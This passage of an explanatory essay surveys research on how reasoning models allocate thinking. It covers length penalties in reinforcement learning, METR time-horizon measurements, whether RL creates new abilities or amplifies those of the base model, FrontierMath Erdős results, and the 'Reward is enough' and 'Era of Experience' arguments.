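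Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the models had sensibly declined to write out an enormous answer. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move is over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. They did well when asked for a short program that would print the moves. This doesn't explain all the failures, since many came with much smaller towers, but it shows that falling effort is not a fault in itself. An agent should stop thinking when further thought is unlikely to change the outcome, so we need to know what more thinking would have achieved before we call stopping a mistake.

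These studies cover models from late 2024 and 2025, and developers have since built better ones. The problem may partly remain, because GPT-6 Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little.

### Putting a price on thinking

The obvious remedy is to put the missing cost back into the reward:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

The same token penalty, λ, can favour a short answer to an easy question and long reasoning on a hard one. Suppose λ is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. A model answers an easy question correctly 98 per cent of the time if it responds immediately, and 99 per cent of the time after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning gains 0.01 but incurs a penalty of 0.02, so the model should skip it. On a hard question, 20,000 tokens of reasoning raise the success rate from 10 to 60 per cent. The gain of 0.50 exceeds the penalty of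 0.20, so the model should reason before answering.

This kind of length penalty also lets GRPO learn from a group in which all eight answers are correct, because the shorter ones now score higher. But when all eight are wrong, it rewards the shortest failure. If seven wrong answers are equally long and one is shorter, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the shorter one an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get among seven wrong ones. The model would learn to fail quickly on the problems where it most needs to persist. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) largely avoids this by penalizing length only when the answer is correct.

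*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies Russell and Wefald's idea more directly. It rewards reasoning for how much it raises the model's probability of giving the right answer, minus a penalty for length. Models trained this way wrote 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens and performed about as well as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) went further in *AdaptThink* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between reasoning first and answering immediately. On three sets of maths problems, its answers were 53 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points.

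So reinforcement learning can teach a model when to stop, at least on questions that resemble its training. But a person still has to choose λ, and using a single value means treating every mistake as equally serious. An extra hour of checking would be wasted on a pub quiz answer but worthwhile for a drug dose. In the 1991 theory, these stakes are part of the value of each action, and the agent would have to work them out from the situation. With many commercial models, the user makes part of the decision by picking a level of effort.

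### Control inside the model

Counting tokens also misses the thinking that a model does without writing it down, which is now considerable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how well Astra answers without written reasoning. It probably succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough, with a full range from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the collection. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes only by 2028.

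In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described part of what goes on inside a model during such thinking in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. The researchers looked for internal patterns that correspond to things the model could put into words, found them in a band of its middle layers, and called the set the J-space.

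The model can use the same pattern in the J-space for different purposes. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost much of its ability to reason in several steps. This shows that the patterns contribute to the model's reasoning and don't merely accompany it.

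Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the parallel with the brain, which their own research helped to establish. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the finding does not show whether the model has subjective experience. It also leaves most questions about metareasoning unanswered. A workspace lets the model hold a thought and use it for several purposes, but a model with a good workspace could still fill it with the wrong thoughts or persist with a hopeless approach for hours.

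### Long tasks

Poor decisions about what to think about do limited harm in a two-minute problem, but in a task that lasts days they can lead an agent to follow a bad idea for most of the available time or finish the wrong half of the job. The most widely used measurements of long tasks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley.

METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to AI agents. It sets each task's length from the times of the people who succeeded, using their geometric mean, as a review on the blog emptysqua.re explains. For each model it then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

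p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t = h. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's horizons for a series of models:

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
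| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

A 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent success means that the model would fail about half of all 12-hour tasks, so nobody can rely on it for work of that length. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, which it later lowered, was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent. On the curve through those two points, the model would complete a four-hour task about two times in three and a 29-hour task about two times in five. Extending the curve to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of nine seconds.

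That last figure is not credible, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) helps to explain why. Across METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for the models than 30-minute tasks, and that difficulty rose steadily with length only outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

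The longest time horizons are the least certain. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few for it to fail. METR put the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026 it published a harder set, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

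The most important limitation for metareasoning is the design of METR's original tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how these tasks differ from real work. Few of the tasks require the efficient use of a limited resource, few penalize mistakes, and a program can score them all. The models had no time limit and a generous allowance of tokens. A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can keep working on a task without losing its way completely, but an agent could achieve one while wasting most of its effort.

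### Why checkable tasks run longest

Developers have been able to give models a great deal of practice on software and maths because a program can score these tasks and so supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

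Checks also help while the agent is working. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of them. If it never notices, it will get through all 50 only about 8 per cent of the time. If tests reveal nine out of ten mistakes and the agent repairs those, its chance rises to about 78 per cent. The tests also spare the agent much of the metareasoning. A failed test shows which part to think about next, and once every test passes, the agent can stop. A strategy paper has no such tests, so its writer has to judge whether another day's work would improve it.

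Being able to check results isn't enough, though. In one METR experiment, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*, agents worked on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where timing the training shows whether an idea works. METR looked for the budget above which people achieved more than an agent with the same money. Its very uncertain estimate was that people spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed.

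Six models could each spend up to $10,000 on a run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5 per cent faster, an improvement people would have achieved for roughly $3,750. Agents often made small improvements more cheaply than people but fell behind as budgets grew. In the 1991 theory's terms, the value of their further computations fell too quickly. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

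Records of real work show the same unevenness. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finished research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of requests to write code for running finished models, even though people can test such code. Some of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate, a caveat from OpenAI reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

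The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The models' general benchmark scores would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from differences in how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that a company's own expert might do the same job up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and the predicted horizons are extrapolations, not measurements. His comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how long an agent can work reliably in an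 office, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving, because the companies have published only a few months of comparable figures.

### Choosing what is worth doing

All these measurements start after somebody has decided the task is worth doing. That decision is also metareasoning, on a larger scale. For example, a research group that picks a question is choosing what to think about for the next year.

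In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to build. Agents had taken on more of every stage of research since January, but they rarely did high-level planning. Even on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to step in more than half the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

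Agents seldom plan research at OpenAI, but that may be because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. More direct evidence of whether agents can plan research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

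Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But the agents' task was easier than choosing a topic, since somebody had given them a question worth asking. They still had to decide which experiments would settle it and how much evidence was enough, and a capable engineer could go wrong in those decisions rather than in the programming.

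METR's November tests included a similar task, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would need a lot of experience to improve this kind of judgment. If a research project takes three months, one GRPO group of eight attempts uses two years of an agent's time, and the outcome may depend as much on luck as on the choice of project. Agents can run in parallel and work much faster than people, which shortens the wait. But many experiments need scarce computing power, and it can take years to learn whether a result was important. A second model that predicted which projects experts will admire, like the one for the client's taste in letters, would avoid the wait, but it would also learn the experts'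 mistakes.

The division of labour has nevertheless begun to shift. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Those who worked on initial text training credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that one researcher in the same survey claimed to be better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

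## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

In the number game described earlier, reward helped a model that already checked its work much more than one that rarely did. If all reinforcement learning worked this way, it could bring out abilities that a model had picked up from text but could not supply any that the text left out.

Any test of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has to limit the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any proof or program if its attempts were unlimited. The useful question is whether a model can do something after reinforcement learning that its base model could not do in any feasible number of attempts.

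### Counting attempts

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Nobody knows p, so researchers collect n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible choices, and 56 of them miss both correct answers, so pass@5 is 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 20 per cent into the simpler formula would give 0.67, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

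Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k when k is large. In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems on 5 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 18 | 60.3 | 60 |
| 256 | nearly 100 | 60 |

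With one attempt, the trained model looks about eleven times better. With 18 or more attempts, the base model solves more of the problems, because training made six of them easy but the other four harder.

### The base model as a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. This happened in maths, programming and questions about images. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The base models overtook the trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts.

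They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as GRPO trained it on 2,000 maths problems. On 821 other problems of the same kind, its scores were:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain came early in training, before most of the loss. At 256 attempts, the model had lost only about 7 problems after 150 steps, but about 43 by the end.

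On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one batch of programming problems, a different trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found the answers typical of what the base model would write. That check covered only two problems, so it is weaker evidence than the crossings, where the base model overtakes the trained one as both get more attempts.

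They concluded that existing reinforcement learning methods leave a model's reasoning within the limits of its base model. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, exceeded those limits. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned by reinforcement, so the comparison can't show whether the new reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1's larger base model or from its reinforcement learning.

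### Right answers by luck

A high pass@k can also overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A separate language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. On this stricter measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

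Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and, after they set aside an ambiguous case, for 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a sample read by hand.

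Such judgments depend on how strict the reader is. One of the two solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905, so the two mistakes cancel and the final answer of 73 is right. A lenient reader would accept this solution because its method is sound, but a strict one would reject it for the arithmetic. This difference may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

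Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the final answer favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts reason soundly and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are right 10 per cent of the time. In a large GRPO group, sound attempts then get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound attempts get −0.36. This explains how existing sound reasoning becomes more common, but the reward cannot favour sound reasoning if no attempt contains it.

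### Longer training and new combinations

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too soon. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that longer training expands what a model can do. According to Wen and colleagues, it suggested that earlier studies had trained on a single subject, such as maths, and had ended before real exploration could begin. Longer training produced new patterns of reasoning, though with some loss in pass@k. But longer training can't be enough on its own, because the model that Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps could solve fewer problems as training went on. A wider variety of tasks may matter at least as much.

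*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most carefully controlled evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. The model had to predict what functions with meaningless names do to strings of letters, a task that could not have appeared in its training text. It first learned each function separately, then had to predict the result of combining functions without seeing their definitions. For example, if one function reverses a string and another repeats it, applying both to "abc" gives "cbacba".

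Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included problems that combined two functions, the model learned to combine pairs it had not practised and to handle longer chains. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had neither effect. The skill learned through reinforcement learning also carried over to a task of reaching a target number by arithmetic, where the model knew the basic operations but had not practised combining them.

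A blog post about the paper, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), compares pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. On single functions, the earlier model caught up with the trained one as attempts increased, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On chains of three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead even with many attempts. Tests on problems that a base model can already sometimes solve may therefore hide what reinforcement learning adds on harder ones.

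Other experiments show that this doesn't always work. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of problems in a special form of arithmetic. If the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that Yuan and colleagues' model could start with pairs, while the model in *Select and Improve* had to start with at least three parts. A model that has never linked two problems may fail every attempt at a longer chain, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the attempts in a group fail.

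*OMEGA* (2025) found still less transfer in maths. Reinforcement learning made models much better at separate skills, but often not at problems that combined them. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that how the steps are combined also matters. Models learned to split a calculation into two parts of similar size before they learned long, one-sided chains, some of which remained difficult.

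Training on combined tasks seems to help more than training on their parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked maths problems also improved on chains of three problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4 per cent on these chains, compared with 40.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4, compared with 58.5. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. But the *Composition-RL* scores are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the same chains if given hundreds of attempts.

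### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths and tracked its results on individual problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. But a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the average across problems fell and hid these gains.

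Some of those gains would occur by chance. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. A second experiment is therefore more convincing. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts in a group had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO does not update on such groups, but this version gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made those answers less likely and other answers more likely.

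They attribute the usual losses to too much training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem an average of once in eight attempts is virtually certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can hurt performance on other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

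Their own method spends most of its updates on problems the model hasn't solved yet. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it solved 19 (63.3 per cent) within 256 attempts, compared with 16 (53.3 per cent) for the base model and 14 (46.7 per cent) for GRPO. On the other three benchmarks, it finished within half a point of the base model. The method is good at preventing losses relative to the base model, but the evidence that it adds much comes largely from a difference of three problems on AIME 2025.

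*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Since the teacher introduces the new patterns of reasoning, the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation and doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough.

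Researchers have also studied how training changes the networks internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and counts them as new abilities. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models change nearly linearly during training, and takes this as evidence that training mostly amplifies existing reasoning. Both observations could be correct, because a feature that is at first too weak to detect can grow steadily until it affects reasoning.

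According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, most researchers now think the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model is to being able to do the task. It makes a model more reliable on tasks where the model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

### What a one-in-a-million ability is worth

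Reinforcement learning could still contribute to AGI even if every ability were already in the base model. Suppose a base model can repair a certain fault in a firm's billing software once in a million attempts. It would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At an hour per attempt, that would take one agent about 79 years. Training that raised the success rate to 90 per cent would give the firm an agent that can do the job, which it did not have before.

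Using pass@k also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. Automatic tests may do this for the software repair, but reading thousands of strategy papers to find the good one is impractical. When work cannot be checked reliably, the success rate of a single attempt matters far more than whether one of hundreds of attempts is good.

The chance of completing a long task, like the robot's plan of 20 actions, is the product of the success rates of its steps. Raising the rate for each of 20 steps from 5 to 90 per cent would raise the chance of finishing from about one in 10²⁶ to 12 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning can build complex reasoning that the base model lacked by making it better at sub-tasks it could already solve. This could be called creating an ability, since the model can now do the whole task, or bringing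 one out, since it could already do the steps.

Several rounds of training might extend a model's abilities further. Imagine a base model that solves problems at level one once in 10 attempts, at level two once in 10,000, and at level three once in 10 million. Practice at level one might raise its success rate at level two to one in 10, and practice at level two might do the same for level three. Each round would only strengthen something the model could already do occasionally, but by the end it could solve problems that the base model, in practice, could not. Yuan and colleagues' longer chains are a small example of learning from easier problems in this way, whereas Yue and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 problems throughout.

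The rounds could also fail. If practice at level one narrows the range of solutions the model tries, it may remove the unusual approach needed at level three. Somebody also has to supply the next level. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already covers the desired behaviour well. Each new level would have to be close enough to the last that the model already covers the new behaviour well.

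The experiments are therefore evidence against the hope that more practice on a fixed set of questions will produce abilities very different from anything in the training text. But they don't show what reinforcement learning could achieve with tasks that keep getting harder.

### What the game gave AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest case of reinforcement learning creating an ability. It started from random play and learned only from games against itself. A random player doesn't already have this ability just because it could in principle make the same moves. If it makes 100 moves with about 200 legal choices each time, its chance of producing any particular sequence is about one in 10²³⁰.

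The game made this possible in several ways. Its rules are exact, so AlphaZero could look ahead correctly, find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and train the network on those moves. Simulating a game takes little computation, so AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games. Every game also has a clear result. Even when two very weak players meet, one of them wins, so beginners get a useful signal, whereas a language model may fail every attempt at a hard question and get none. Because AlphaZero played itself, competition also kept the games at a suitable difficulty, much as it did in hide-and-seek.

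Yue and colleagues discuss how training on human writing makes language models different. A model that began by producing random text would almost never earn a reward, so it needs this training. But the training also keeps the model close to what people tend to write, so it is harder for the model to discover a way of reasoning that nobody has written down.

A program can check a formal proof exactly, so a language model learning mathematics has clear rules and results, as AlphaZero did in Go. But mathematics has no opponent that supplies problems of the right difficulty, and a rejected proof may give little indication of how close it was to being correct.

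### New results on open problems

Problems that nobody has solved might settle the question, since a model can't have copied the answers. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest, and all were unsolved in August. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

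A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all its attempts, which cost over $220,000, it resolved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
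| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is one example, and 3, 5, 6, 7 is another, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

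These results are new in the sense that no proof of any of the five existed in August for the model to reproduce. The checker makes it very unlikely that the proofs are wrong. Luck isn't a good explanation, at least for problem 74, because Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, judged after a first look that its six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. They also warn that an open problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, so mathematicians will need time to decide how many of the ideas are new.

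But the results don't show that reinforcement learning made the difference. Astra's training on text, its size, its calculation tools, its helper agents and its offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers could also have contributed. The models it beat differ from it in more than reinforcement learning, so comparing them with Astra can't isolate that effect. More solutions have followed, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, but a finished proof doesn't show which stage of training enabled the model to find it.

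A proper test would give Astra's base model the same problems, tools and budget. The base model might fail because it couldn't operate the tools, so it would first need some training in using them, without any practice at finding proofs. Astra's single run through the benchmark cost roughly $20,000, so 256 attempts at every problem would cost about $5 million. If the base model still never solved problem 74, which Astra solved every time, that would be strong evidence that later training had enabled something the base model could not do in any feasible number of attempts. To credit reinforcement learning in particular, the researchers would also need to test a copy of the model that had gone through all the later training except reinforcement learning.

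## The case for and against reinforcement learning as the main route

A clean test on Astra's base model would measure only the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used. According to the best-known argument for reinforcement learning, which is much more general, an agent that gets good enough at earning reward in a rich enough world will have had to acquire every ability on Russell's list.

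### Why reward might be enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made this argument while they were all at DeepMind. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and his co-authors, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, are the three who gave options their mathematical form in 1999. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rewards can express a very wide range of goals.
2. In a complex world, even a simple goal takes many different abilities to pursue well.
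3. An agent that earns a great deal of reward in such a world must therefore have those abilities.
4. An agent can learn to earn that much reward by trial and error.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. The agent could begin by picking up pebbles nearby, but to collect more it would have to find beaches, learn how tides move pebbles and persuade people to help. It might eventually set up a company to collect them. On this view, the choice of reward matters little, because many goals require the same abilities if the agent pursues them far enough.

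The same reasoning extends to cumulative learning, new actions and the management of thought, the three capabilities that AGI may still lack after language. An animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, and it will eat better if it can use what it learnt from earlier trees. The pebble company is an example of a new action, one that nobody had listed. And an animal that is still working out the best escape route when the lion arrives will be killed and earn no more reward, so it needs to know when to stop thinking.

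The third step holds only for agents that do extremely well. Squirrels have gathered nuts for millions of years in the same natural world as people, but they have never built machines to harvest them. An agent with a small brain, or with a learning rule that stops at the first decent strategy, can earn a steady reward without acquiring language or science. A rich environment makes these abilities useful, but whether an agent acquires them also depends on how it learns.

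Critics said the argument fails to explain intelligence. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and said the paper repeated its claims instead of giving specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that maximising reward explains knowledge, learning, perception or language. Even if both are right, reinforcement learning could still produce an AGI, because engineers don't need a theory of animal intelligence if the fourth step is true.

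Silver and colleagues offer only a conjecture for that step. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning would fail in some environments. Their examples, such as AlphaZero, come from environments far simpler than the natural world. Evolution, which they describe as maximising reproductive success, is probably the best evidence that something like reward can produce general intelligence. But evolution took billions of years across a whole planet. Reward may well be enough in principle, so most of the practical dispute is about how much time and resources it would need.

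### Learning from experience

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a good enough foundation. They thought progress from human data was slowing. Developers had used, or would soon use, most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and no text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. An agent's own experience doesn't run out in the same way, because as the agent improves, it gets into new situations and produces more useful data. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

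Unlike a chatbot, each agent they have in mind would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of its own actions. It could also reason without human language if it found a more efficient way.

Its rewards would also come from what its actions achieved, which Silver and Sutton call grounded reward. For example, an agent that proposes cake recipes could be rewarded based on whether people who ate the cake said they enjoyed it. If an expert instead scored each recipe before anyone baked it, the agent couldn't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes an excellent cake. Silver and Sutton think that relying on this kind of expert judgment limits what an agent can discover.

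They also explain why earlier reinforcement learning did not lead to general agents. It succeeded in games and simulations, where the problem is closed and the reward exact, but not on open-ended problems. Training on human text then gave models breadth, but they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They propose combining the breadth of human text with the discovery that reinforcement learning allows, so an agent would not have to start from nothing as AlphaZero did.

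AlphaProof supports this less than it first appears to, because a proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go and returns a result almost at once. It takes weeks to find out whether a health assistant's advice improved someone's sleep, and the person may have slept better for another reason. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay and suggest that the time needed for drug trials and other physical experiments may naturally limit the pace of AI progress.

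Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), the company's first funding round was reportedly around a billion dollars.

### Options and Knowledge

Sutton's more specific design, OaK (options and knowledge), is a form of model-based reinforcement learning in which the agent keeps inventing larger actions, called options. *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of a talk he gave, describes a cycle of five steps. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model.

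Sutton illustrated the idea in a lecture at MIT in May 2026 with a video of a baby exploring toys, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Suppose the baby pulls a string and a toy makes a sound. The sound is the feature, making it happen again is the subtask, and pulling the string is the option. Once the baby can predict what pulling the string will do, it can make that action part of a plan, perhaps to get a parent's attention.

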